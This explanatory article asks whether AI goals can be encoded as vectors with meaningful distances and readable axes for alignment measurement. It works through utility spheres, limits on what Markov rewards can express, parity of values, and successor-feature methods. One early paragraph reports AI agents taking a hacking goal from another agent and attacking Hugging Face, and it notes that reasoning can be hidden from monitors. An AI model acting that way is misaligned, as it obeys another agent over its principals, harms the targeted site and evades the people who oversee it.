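# Representing AI goals and plans as vectors: whether a measurable goal space is possible

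## The proposal and what it requires

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. A recurring proposal in the field is to represent a system's goal as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that picks out a point in a space, as latitude and longitude pick out a point on a map. If researchers could place a system's actual goal and the goal its developers intended in the same space, they could measure the distance between them. If the coordinates also meant something to people, researchers could say in what respect the goals differ. Some versions also represent plans, the steps for reaching a goal, as vectors.

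Measuring an AI system's goals is attractive because the usual check, watching what the system does, covers only the situations that somebody thought to test. *Axes of planning in LLMs*, a forum post about large language models (the systems behind chatbots), mentions two robots that walk a mile north every day. One is trying to reach the North Pole, while the other simply walks north. An observer could watch for weeks without telling them apart, until a wall blocked the way and only the pole-seeking robot looked for a route around it. If a measurement placed their goals far apart, the observer would know that they differed before either robot met the wall.

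Behaviour can also hide a goal that an agent has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent crossing a grid may miss the target it is trying to reach because it has a mistaken picture of the grid. The study therefore examines the model's internal representations as well as its moves.

In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) asks for definitions of *goal* and *belief* precise enough to measure both in an AI system. Levine points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. He also cites an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent, rather than a human, gave them that goal. Investigators reconstructed the attack from the agents' written reasoning, but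 newer models can do more and more of their reasoning without writing it down. Even a perfect measure of goals would miss a drone's false beliefs. If its map marks a highway as the delivery address, the drone will set the pizza down in traffic, even though the distance between its goal and the desired one is zero.

A distance would also measure the degree of misalignment. According to *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024), most earlier work treated misalignment as one global characteristic of a system, often as simply present or absent. A system with a position in a goal space could be close to what one group of people wants and far from what another group wants, and it would be useful to know both distances.

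### Goals, plans and the numbers that stand for them

A *goal* is what a system's choices tend to bring about, or what something inside the system organises them to bring about. The second half of the definition covers failed attempts. A runner who trains for the Boston marathon but drops out at the twentieth mile still had the goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), which brings together work on goals from cognitive science and computer science, is the source of the marathon example. To separate goals from habits, Abel and Ho use a classic experiment in which researchers move the water in a rat's maze. They take it as evidence of a goal if the rat soon stops running to the old spot.

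A *plan* is an ordered, possibly branching, set of intended steps towards a goal. For example, a plan for running a race might be to run a little further each week, rest if the knee hurts, and turn up on race day. Many plans can serve the same goal, so plans need to be described separately from goals.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone prefers. If a traveller gives a beach holiday 10, the mountains 6 and staying at home 0, the sizes of the gaps matter as well as the order. This traveller is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the beach and a 40% chance of home, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Doubling every number and adding five gives 25, 17 and 5, and the gamble is still worth exactly as much as the mountains (0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if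 a person's preferences between gambles satisfy four consistency conditions, some utility function *u* describes them, and so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Two different lists of numbers can therefore represent the same goal, as Abel and Ho stress, which makes it hard to measure differences between goals by comparing the numbers.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and training pushes the agent to increase the total. For example, a parent who pays a child a coin for each page read has set up a reward function, but the child may come to love reading, coins, or books with large print. Similarly, Levine notes that an AI agent often does not adopt its training reward as its goal, especially outside its training environment. Developers therefore cannot assume that the reward function they wrote is the system's goal.

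A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. For example, a driver's policy for amber lights might be to brake if there is room and otherwise carry on. Some policies also take a goal as input, much as a taxi driver applies the same skills to a new address for each passenger. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines its agents as policies that map a goal and what has happened so far to an action.

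*Activations* are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. *The Story So Far*, a guide to interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), gives the example of a network with three neurons. A researcher runs many texts about cats through it and averages each neuron's activations. The result is three numbers, say 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, and later inputs that produce similar numbers are probably about cats.

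An *embedding* is a rule that assigns a vector to each item in a set. A computer's colour picker embeds colours by giving each an amount of red, green and blue. Language models embed words and sentences using far more coordinates, which nobody labelled in advance. A *goal space* is a set of possible goals in which each goal is a point, with a defined distance between any two points. Each coordinate is an *axis*, and an axis is interpretable if a person can say what a higher or lower value on it means.

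### A version from October 2024

The forum user TristanTrim stated the proposal unusually directly in *How I'd like alignment to get done (as of 2024-10-18)* (2024). The plan is to settle on an encoding of "human-friendly" values, then switch on a self-improving AI with that encoding as its target. TristanTrim says that nobody knows how to do either step.

The plan has nine steps. It begins with a theory that could predict when a system would start to improve itself, and large models of the world, which today's language models may already provide. The next step is a taxonomy of value targets, which are ways to refer to what an AI should aim at. These range from short phrases such as "human values" or "global values" to elaborate schemes that draw on readings of many people's brains. TristanTrim wants the list to include diverse worldviews.

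Vectors come in at step four, where researchers would look up the embeddings of all these targets in existing models and study how they relate to one another and whether those relations hold across models. They would hope to find a mapping into "a semantic space and vector within that space" that could serve as the thing to optimise. TristanTrim's related post *Zoom Out* explains that the inputs or outputs of each layer of a network form a vector in a semantic space, and that this space contains distributions. On this view, a concept is more naturally a cloud of points than a single point.

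The remaining steps are checks. Researchers would ask how a system would behave if it pursued the target with superhuman ability. They would embed the targets of individual people, groups and civilisation as a whole in the same space, and try to prove that the chosen vector lies within the region those human targets occupy. The world would then have to agree politically to the chosen target, and someone would recheck the calculations.

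TristanTrim says the plan has few concrete details and is closer to a map of unsolved problems. An embedding of the phrase "human values" represents the phrase, but the plan has yet to show that a machine optimising in that direction would do what the phrase describes. People who replied to the proposal disputed whether Goodhart's law (a measure becomes unreliable once someone optimises it) would ruin such a target. The plan also only uses the vector to write a goal into a system before anyone turns it on, whereas early warning would require reading a goal out of a system that already exists.

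The idea has several sources. *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, another forum proposal, suggests letting an AI learn all kinds of concepts and then choosing one of them as its goal. The post describes this approach as a generalisation of three earlier proposals. TristanTrim commented that it sounded a lot like the 2024 plan, and another commenter, recalling their own older essay on a related theme, could no longer remember who had first hinted at that idea. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, arrived at goal vectors because they wanted one agent that could take many different goals.

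In *may research note* (2026), researchers recorded a model's activations while it acted on a value and while it acted against it, and took the average difference as that value's vector. They then tested whether the similarity between two values' vectors predicted how a model trained on one value would do when tested on the other. Across 72 pairs of values, the rank correlation was about 0.32. A perfect forecast would score 1, and results from training a second, similar model scored about 0.63. The result is modest, but it is the kind of advance prediction the proposal is meant to provide.

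### Two distances that are easy to confuse

A taxi passenger asks for the airport in a city that has two, and the driver heads for the wrong one. The kilometres left to that airport are a *state-to-goal distance*, which is how far the present situation is from the one the driver is trying to reach. The distance between that airport and the one the passenger meant is a *goal-to-goal distance*. As the taxi drives on, the state-to-goal distance shrinks to zero, but the goal-to-goal distance stays the same.

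Distances from a state to a goal are common in AI research and often easy to compute. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) includes a task in which an agent must fetch a cube and carry it to a target square. Distance is the number of squares sideways plus the number up or down. With the agent at (1, 1), the cube at (4, 3) and the target at (4, 7), the agent is 3 + 2 = 5 squares from the cube, and the cube is 0 + 4 = 4 squares from the target. The study also shows that a single number of this sort may leave out information needed to choose a move. When the researchers kept only the value of the agent's position, meaning how well it could do from there, many situations that required different moves had the same value.

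The study of the language model agent on a grid likewise tests whether the model's activations encode how far the agent has to go. A positive result would show that the agent keeps track of its progress, but not whether it is heading where its developers want, which is what the alignment proposal needs to measure.

### Four requirements

The proposal bundles together four claims, and researchers can test each of them on its own.

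The proposal requires an *encoding* that assigns a vector to every relevant goal. For some goals this is easy. Levine describes a tradition in theoretical neuroscience that writes a goal as a probability distribution over what an agent would like to observe. A creature whose distribution puts almost all the probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. If there are finitely many possible observations, the distribution is a finite list of numbers, which is a vector. It is less obvious which numbers would represent "run the marathon without getting injured", let alone "be a good friend". An encoding that uses a model's own concepts must also keep working when those concepts change. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* rejects goals that point at things inside an AI's model because they are open to "ontology breaks", in which the system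 reorganises its concepts and the old pointer no longer picks out the same thing.

The goal space needs a *metric*, a measure of distance on which a small number means small harm. A metric must, among other things, give the same distance from A to B as from B to A, and some natural candidates fail even this requirement. Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, measures the extra surprise from expecting one probability distribution when another is true. If one listener's goal distribution is 50% music and 50% silence, and another's is 90% music and 10% silence, the divergence is about 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other.

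Making the distance reflect harm is harder than making it symmetric. Two goals for a care robot might agree on ninety-nine coordinates and differ only on whether the patient's consent matters, and most ready-made formulas would assign them a small distance. Choosing the right weights requires already knowing what matters and how much, which was the original problem. A reply to the forum post *Distance functions are hard* summarizes the post as arguing that specifying a good distance is not much easier than specifying a good objective.

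The proposal requires a *reading*, a way to obtain the vector from a real model. Behaviour alone is not enough because, as Levine explains, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world without further assumptions. A drone that lands in traffic, for example, may have a harmful goal or a bad map. Researchers therefore train *probes*, small models that predict some fact from another model's activations, in the hope that the goal is one of the facts they can predict. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) expresses doubt that there is an objective quantity to find, and argues that a measure of goal-directedness only indicates how well some formal model fits the system.

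Finally, the space must have *axes*, meaning coordinates that people can interpret. Researchers might still be able to measure distances using a thousand unlabelled numbers, but they couldn't tell from those numbers that a system had come to care less about honesty.

Any one of these can hold without the others. Telephone numbers encode every subscriber, but neighbouring numbers do not belong to similar people. A table of travel times between towns gives distances without coordinates, and a map drawn from it can be turned to any angle, so its axes need not mean anything. Similarly, *may research note* computed similarities among twenty values, laid the values out on a plane to match, and only then looked for a meaning in the plane's dimensions, which it describes tentatively. A probe may detect one trait in one model even if no wider space of goals exists. Psychologists can agree on axes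 for human values even if nobody can locate an AI model on them.

The usefulness of a partial success depends on which part is missing. If only the axes were missing, developers could tell that something had gone wrong, but not what. If only the metric were missing, they could describe how a system's goal differs from the one they wanted, but not whether the difference was dangerous. Without a reading, people could still use the space to state the goal they want, but they couldn't check whether a system has it. A gap in the encoding is the hardest problem to notice, because a goal with no vector of its own would either go unmeasured or show up as the nearest goal that has one.

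## Which goals can be written as vectors

A utility function over a finite list of outcomes is a vector. The traveller's ratings of the beach, the mountains and home form a list of three numbers, and *n* outcomes would give a list of *n*. Adding the same constant to every rating, or multiplying every rating by the same positive number, leaves the goal unchanged, so a useful encoding has to map all equivalent lists to the same point.

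### Goals on a sphere

Subtracting the list's mean from every number cancels any added constant. Dividing the result by its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squares, cancels any multiplier.

Suppose Ana rates the beach, the mountains and home at (1, 0.5, 0), and Ben rates them at (3, 2, 1). Subtracting Ana's mean of 0.5 gives (0.5, 0, −0.5), and dividing that by its length of about 0.71 gives (0.71, 0, −0.71). Subtracting Ben's mean of 2 gives (1, 0, −1), and dividing that by its length of about 1.41 gives the same vector, so their different ratings represent the same goal.

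Carla likes the mountains best and rates the three at (10, 20, 0). Her vector becomes (0, 10, −10) and then (0, 0.71, −0.71). For two vectors of length 1, multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products gives the cosine of the angle between them. For Ana and Carla the sum is 0.5, so their goals lie 60 degrees apart.

Because all these vectors have length 1, they lie on a sphere. Subtracting the mean removes one dimension and fixing the length removes another, so the goals over *n* outcomes form a sphere of dimension *n* − 2. With three outcomes it is a circle, and with four it is the surface of a ball. Opposite points represent goals that reverse each other's every preference. A traveller who does not care what happens has no point on the sphere, because subtracting the mean leaves only zeros, which cannot be rescaled to length 1.

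A person's position on the circle shows the strength of their preferences as well as their order. Each of the six possible rankings of three outcomes, leaving out ties, occupies an arc of 60 degrees. Ana is in the middle of the arc for beach, then mountains, then home, and Carla is in the middle of the next one. If Ana's tastes moved towards Carla's within this arc, her ranking would stay the same, but she would come to like the mountains almost as much as the beach. She would then want better odds of getting the beach before she risked a guaranteed mountain holiday for it.

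For a short list of outcomes, this encoding works for every goal except indifference, and people can read its axes because each coordinate corresponds to one named outcome. It is impractical for long lists. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word replies, and nobody could write down a utility for each of them, so any practical encoding has to summarise these utilities.

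### The list of outcomes changes the angle

Suppose a travel agent lists the mountains twice, once for each of two hotels, and neither Ana nor Carla prefers one hotel to the other. Ana's list becomes (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and Carla's becomes (10, 20, 20, 0). The same calculation now gives an angle of about 65 degrees between their goals, although neither has changed her preferences. With ten such hotels, the angle is about 70 degrees. If the agent instead lists staying at home twice, the angle falls to about 50 degrees, because an outcome that both travellers rank last now takes up more of the list.

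Giving each of the two hotels half the weight of the beach, in both the means and the sums, restores the angle to 60 degrees. But someone has to choose the weights, and that choice affects how similar two goals look. If outcomes are weighted by their probability, two goals for a power station that differ only on whether to prevent a one-in-a-million meltdown could look almost identical. Distances between reward functions depend on the same kind of choice.

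There may also be no neutral list of outcomes to start from. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent has a description of the world and a separate reward function that evaluates it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) develops an alternative in which both emerge together from the agent's goal. On that view, a traveller who collects hotel soap would count the two hotels as different outcomes, but one who wants a view of the peaks would not.

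### Strict priorities

A hospital robot might have orders to choose the safer of two options, however small the difference, and to consider speed only when both are equally safe. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, credits the best-known example to the economist Gérard Debreu. If safety and speed both vary continuously, no utility function that assigns each option a real number can represent these preferences.

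A single score cannot represent a goal that ranks options by safety first and uses speed only to break ties, if safety varies continuously. At each level of safety, the fast option must score higher than the slow one, so their scores are the ends of an interval on the number line. Intervals for different levels cannot overlap, because every option at a safer level must score higher than every option at a less safe one. Each interval therefore contains at least one fraction that no other interval contains. But a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so the number line cannot hold an interval for every level.

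Rizza restores a utility function by allowing infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. If ε is an infinitesimal, safety + ε × speed ranks the options correctly, because ε times any ordinary gain in speed is smaller than any ordinary gain in safety.

A digital controller can avoid the problem because it works with finitely many levels. If safety runs from 0 to 10 and speed from 0 to 99, both in whole points, then 100 × safety + speed puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. But the distance between goals then becomes a poor measure of how differently robots would behave. Suppose two robots put safety first, but one breaks ties in favour of speed and the other in favour of slowness. They disagree about every tie, yet their goals are only about 10 degrees apart over the 1,100 possible outcomes. If safety is measured in tenths of a point,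 the angle shrinks to about 1 degree. The two robots would still behave very differently in a hospital where most options are equally safe.

### Rewards on single steps

One way to shorten the list is to score single steps instead of whole histories. Suppose a night guard passes 20 doors and can lock each one or leave it open. The night can turn out in about a million ways, but a reward for each action at each door takes only 40 numbers. Researchers call a reward function *Markov* if it depends only on the present situation and action, not on anything earlier.

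In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can express as a Markov reward for an agent to maximise. They considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the histories that a policy might produce. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If the agent's state is only its position, no Markov reward makes the four constant policies (always left, right, up or down) better than all the others.

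Their simplest interesting case gives an agent the same two actions in two situations and requires it to choose a different one in each. Suppose the guard has only a front door and a back door, and the owner wants exactly one of them locked. Let locking the front door earn *f* more than leaving it open, and let locking the back door earn *b* more. Locking only the front door has to earn more than locking neither, so *f* must be positive, and by the same argument *b* must be positive too. Locking both doors then earns *f* + *b*, which is more than locking either one alone, so no choice of *f* and *b* gives the owner what they want.

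The owner's goal is easy to write as a utility function over the whole night, with values (0, 1, 1, 0) for the outcomes both locked, only the front locked, only the back locked and neither locked. The goal is missing only from the shorter list. Such gaps are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

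*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that these limits apply to rewards that use the same description of the situation as the environment. A richer description can remove them. If the guard's situation at the back door includes whether the front door is locked, the owner can pay for locking the back door in one case and for leaving it open in the other. That takes six numbers instead of four. A task that depends on everything the guard did at 20 doors takes about two million numbers instead of 40, which eliminates the saving.

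Another option is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies (those that never choose at random), some collection of Markov rewards can pick out that set. The owner of the two doors could use one reward that counts locked doors and another that counts open doors, and require both counts to be at least one.

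A developer could combine such rewards into a goal space by scoring honesty, speed and safety separately and writing a goal as three weights, which would make a short vector with readable axes. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards can reproduce it too. Many sensible goals are not weighted sums, so this space leaves them out. Suppose a care robot has ten hours to divide between two patients and should do as well as it can for whichever patient gets less. It should give them five hours each. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, giving all ten hours to the first patient scores 6 and an equal split scores 5. With equal weights, every split scores the same. No pair of weights ranks the equal split above every other split.

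Caution causes a similar problem. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so an agent that maximizes average reward takes it. In utility theory, a cautious agent can instead maximize the average of, for example, the square root of its total reward, which is 2.24 for the safe policy and 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can do this across all possible histories, at least if the agent values reward on the next step at least half as much as reward now. If two Markov rewards rank all histories the same way, their totals can differ only by a constant and a multiplier. Intuitively, whether a cautious agent should gamble depends on how much it has already earned, and a reward on single steps leaves that out.

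Their remaining class, *modal* tasks, concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". Two robots might follow the same route, one past open doors and the other past doors that lock behind it, and only the first would comply. For any particular building, someone could work out which rooms allow a return and write a suitable reward. But no single reward works in every building, unless the task does not actually depend on what the agent could do. Even a utility function over whole histories could not distinguish the two robots unless each history included the exits that the robot did not use.

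These results require a reward to rank all policies correctly before it counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate point out that if a task is just one fixed deterministic policy, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They use the stricter standard because training seldom finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect ones. The same reasoning applies to a goal space, because a developer could not use a vector that captured only the ideal behaviour to judge which of two flawed systems was worse.

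Reward functions are only one way to specify an objective. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 of them, including logical formulas about what happens over time, and orders them by what they can express. The formalism a developer chooses for a goal space therefore determines which goals the space can't represent.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

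A utility function gives each outcome a number, so it makes every outcome better than, worse than or exactly as good as every other. Human values may not rank every pair of outcomes this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem exactly equal either. If both were worth 7, a small pay rise at the law firm that lifted the legal career to 7.1 would make it better than the musical one, and it does not seem to.

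In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argues that such options can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*. To show that they are still comparable, she uses the example of Mozart and Michelangelo, who were creative in such different fields that neither seems more creative than the other, though it would be odd to call them exactly equal. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that one small step along the series cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

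Other philosophers explain the same cases without a fourth relation. Some think that one career is better or the two are equal, and that we don't know which. Others attribute the cases to vagueness, since "better career" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. Defenders of this view say it is simpler because everyone already accepts that words are vague. Philosophers have also disputed the chain argument.

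A goal space doesn't have to settle this debate, but it has to allow for each possible answer. If the trouble is only ignorance, the goal is a single point whose location is unknown. If it is vagueness or parity, a single point is too precise, and a set of utility functions represents the goal better. One function might give the legal career 6, the improved legal career 6.5 and music 8, while another gives them 8, 8.5 and 6. Both functions rank the improved legal career above the original, but only the first ranks music above them, so the set leaves the comparison between music and law open.

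The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz gives an account, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that fits this picture well. On his account, one option is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if we may rationally prefer either. Each permissible set of preferences could then be a point on the sphere, and the goal would be the region those points cover. However, the distance between two goals would no longer be obvious, because two regions can overlap while their far edges are a long way apart. Someone would have to decide whether to measure between the nearest points, the farthest points or the centres.

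### Goals as programs

Gareth Wild set himself the goal of parking in every space in a supermarket's car park. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd et al., 2024) mentions him as an example of the odd goals people invent, which usually look nothing like "reach this location". A list of outcomes for his goal would need an entry for every subset of spaces he might have parked in. A short program can represent the same goal by recording the spaces he has used and checking whether any are left.

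To study such goals, the researchers asked people to explore a virtual child's bedroom full of toys and invent a single-player game with a score. They translated 98 of these games by hand into small programs. Each program specifies what the player should do and how to award points, and some also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends. A program can then compute a person's score from a record of their play. The games shared many structures, such as "the player holds a ball", and the five most common accounted for almost half of all occurrences. But 63 of the 126 different structures appeared only once, so a fixed set of axes built from the common ones would miss much of what made individual games distinctive.

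Davidson and colleagues also turned each game into a vector by computing 89 features of its program, such as its size, whether any part was redundant, and how closely its parts were related. They then trained a weighted sum of these features to score the human games above randomly damaged copies. Among new games the researchers generated, human judges tended to find those with higher scores more human-like and more fun to play. The vector worked well for recognising plausible games, but unlike the program, it cannot be used to calculate how many points a player earns by throwing a ball into a bin.

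The researchers sorted the generated games into cells by gameplay features to keep them varied, which produced a coarse goal space with readable axes. Human judges rated generated games about as highly as human-made games from the same cells. But games in the same cell differed substantially in what they rewarded, so two different goals can have the same coordinates even when the axes are sensible.

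A vector can be built that does capture what a game rewards. The researchers had 382 recordings of people interacting with the room. Running a game's program on each recording would give 382 scores, which amount to a utility function over 382 outcomes. But as with Ana and Carla, the vector depends on which outcomes are listed. If nobody in the recordings stacked any blocks, two block-stacking games with opposite rules would get identical vectors.

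Some goals are also hard to write as programs. Davidson and colleagues excluded games whose descriptions were unclear or left too much to interpretation, and they say it is not obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. For such goals they suggest a probability distribution over programs, which resembles the set of utility functions for the two careers. *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson and Gureckis, 2024) questions whether researchers should try to reduce every goal to a reward function.

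In robotics, a goal can be written partly as code and partly as a vector. *InterEvolve* (2026) describes a system for humanoid robots that move around and handle objects, in which a program defines the reward for each stage of a task. The program's adjustable constants, such as the target height for an object, form a small vector with readable axes. Raising the target height by ten centimetres is a short move along one axis. Changing the task from lifting an object to sliding it sideways requires editing the code, because no movement along the existing axes can make that change.

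### Some vector always exists

None of these difficulties prevents a goal from having some vector. A computer stores every program, sentence and table as a string of numbers, which is a vector. Varma (1989) points out in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* that some consistent rankings over continuous quantities have no utility function, even when the utility may be an infinite list of numbers compared in order, as letters are when words are alphabetized. But any goal that a person can state has a finite description, which can serve as the vector. Vectors that are close together can describe very different goals, though, as with "be a good friend" and "be a good fiend", which differ by one letter.

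Researchers who already have a table of distances between goals can write each goal as the list of its distances to all the goals in the table. If they define the distance between two lists as the largest difference on any one coordinate, they recover every entry in the table exactly.

Ordinary straight-line distance can represent fewer sets of distances exactly. For example, if three villages are each an hour's drive from a market town, and every road between villages passes through the town, then the villages are two hours from one another. On a map that matched these times, the town would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of villages, which is impossible with three of them. The best compromise spaces the villages evenly around the town, which puts them 1.73 hours apart instead of 2. The ratio of 2 to 1.73, about 1.15, is the map's *distortion*.

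In 1985 Jean Bourgain proved that any *n* points with distances between them fit into Euclidean space with a distortion of at most a constant times the logarithm of *n*. Going from a thousand goals to a million only doubles this limit. His construction picks many random groups of points, of various sizes. Each point gets one coordinate per group, equal to its distance from the nearest member of that group.

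The number of coordinates can also stay modest. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, guarantees that points in a Euclidean space of any dimension can be mapped to a space with far fewer dimensions while every distance stays nearly the same. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points and with the accuracy required. If every distance may be off by up to 10%, about 3,500 coordinates are enough for a million goals and about 7,000 for a trillion. The usual method makes each new coordinate a random weighted sum of all the old ones.

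Neither theorem provides axes that people can interpret. A coordinate in Bourgain's construction might be the distance to the nearest of 500 randomly chosen goals. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss method mixes the original axes at random, so even if honesty and safety each had their own axis, the new axes would combine them. Someone also has to supply the distances between goals before either theorem can be applied. If those distances put a care robot that respects a patient's consent right next to one that ignores it, the two will still be neighbours in the new space.

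## Agents built to receive a goal as a vector

Some AI agents are already built to take a goal vector as input. In *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, a single agent learns to pursue many goals, each with its own vector. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal in such a system as an embedding paired with a function that scores how well the agent has achieved the goal.

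The goal embedding means little without the reward function. A warehouse robot might receive the vector (3, 7) and a function that awards a point whenever the robot is within half a metre of those coordinates. A second robot with the same vector, but a function that awards a point everywhere else, would have the opposite goal of staying away from them.

An embedding can also represent a picture of the desired scene, or a sentence such as "find a red object or a wooden one". Engineers usually choose the set of goals and write the scoring functions. Colas and colleagues focus mainly on *autotelic* agents, which generate their own goals and score their own progress. These agents have to learn both the embedding and the scoring function, so a developer who wanted to know what one of their vectors meant would have to study the scoring function too.

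### Weights on features

In other systems, the vector lists how much the agent values different things. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) describes each step an agent takes by a list of features, φ, and writes the reward for that step as r = φ·w. The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, so each weight in w gives the worth of one feature. One of the paper's examples is an animal that wants water when thirsty and food when hungry. If the features are drinks and pieces of fruit, the animal might have the weights (4, 1) when thirsty and (1, 4) when hungry.

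Because w stays the same throughout a task, the agent can add up the features first and apply the weights afterwards. The expected totals under a given policy, with later steps counting for less, are its *successor features*, ψ. Suppose each step counts half as much as the one before, a discount of 0.5. A path to the stream brings a drink, another drink and then a piece of fruit, so its successor features are (1.5, 0.25). A path to the orchard brings nothing on the first step and a piece of fruit on each of the next two, which gives (0, 0.75).

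The value of each path is ψ·w. For the thirsty animal, the stream is worth 1.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 6.25 and the orchard is worth 0.75. For the hungry animal, the stream is worth 2.5 and the orchard is worth 3, so it goes to the orchard. When the animal's appetite changes, it only has to multiply ψ by the new weights, because it already knows where both paths lead.

An agent can also combine policies it has learned for different goals. For each action, it estimates the total discounted reward it would get by taking that action and then following each of its stored policies, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. Barreto and colleagues prove that if the estimates are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored one. If the estimates are off by up to ε, it falls short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and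 estimates accurate to within 0.1, the shortfall is at most 2.

This is close to the goal space that the alignment proposal requires. People can interpret each axis if they chose the features. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change which behavior is best, so the goals lie on a sphere, as utilities do. Barreto and colleagues also prove that an agent should do well on a task if it has seen a similar one before, so the distance between goals in this space matters in practice.

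But someone has to choose the features, and if they leave out predators, no set of weights can make the animal avoid them. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) shows that some performance guarantees are possible even when the features cannot express the reward exactly, but the weights still describe only what the features cover. Listing enough features may also be impossible. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) points out that an agent that might have to reach any spot in a continuous space would need a feature for each spot, and so infinitely many features.

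### One vector for any reward

In Touati and Ollivier's alternative, the agent learns the features itself, before anyone gives it a reward. As it explores, it learns two functions that each output a list of *d* numbers. The *backward* function B assigns a vector to each state (situation). The *forward* function F assigns a vector to each combination of a state, an action and a goal vector z, and describes where the agent will go if it takes that action and then pursues z.

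Training adjusts F and B until F(s, a, z)·B(s′) predicts how much time the agent will spend in state s′, with later time discounted, relative to how common s′ was during exploration. The agent can check these predictions without any reward. The predicted time in s′ should equal the time the agent spends there now plus the discounted prediction from its next state, and training uses each observed move to reduce any mismatch.

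Given a reward function r, the agent multiplies each state's vector B(s) by that state's reward and averages the results over its experience to get the vector z = E[r(s)B(s)]. In each state, it then takes the action a that maximizes F(s, a, z)·z.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall, can go to the kitchen or the cellar, and stays where it ends up. During exploration it spent a third of its time in each room. B is (1, 0, 0) for the hall, (0, 1, 0) for the kitchen and (0, 0, 1) for the cellar. If the rewards per step are 0, 3 and 6 in those rooms, z is (0, 1, 2), a third of each reward. With a discount of 0.5, going to the kitchen means one step in the hall and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 discounted step in the kitchen. F is three times these figures, to offset the third in z. For the kitchen, F·z = (3, 3, 0)·(0, 1, 2) = 3. For the cellar, F·z = (3, 0, 3)·(0, 1, 2) = 6, so the robot goes to the cellar.

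The method works because F·z is the total reward the agent can expect if it keeps pursuing z. If F and B are exact, the policy always takes the best action according to a correct estimate of its own future reward, which makes it optimal.

People can also build goals by adding and subtracting vectors. They set z to a place's B to send the agent there, and subtract a multiple of another place's B to make it avoid that place on the way. They add the B vectors of two places to send it to the nearer one. Touati and Ollivier tried goals like these in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman. Their agents completed them without further training, which an agent that had only learned to reach single targets could not have done.

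### What the vector leaves out

The robot in the hall could represent every reward because its vectors had one coordinate for each room. Suppose instead that they have only two coordinates, and B is (1, 0) for the hall and (0, 1) for both other rooms. If the reward is 3 per step in the kitchen and −3 in the cellar, the two cancel and z is (0, 0). The robot then has no preference between the rooms, although the kitchen is plainly better. Touati and Ollivier describe the general rule that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

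In Touati and Ollivier's experiments, short goal vectors mostly lost fine detail. With 25 dimensions, an agent in a maze often stopped right next to its goal because the vector didn't clearly distinguish neighbouring squares. With 75 dimensions, it distinguished them much better. About 100 dimensions were enough to navigate Ms. Pacman from screen images. Touati and Ollivier expect the method to work better for rewards that vary smoothly over long distances, which suits navigation. It would be less suitable for a nursing robot that had to distinguish the right medicine from the wrong one beside it.

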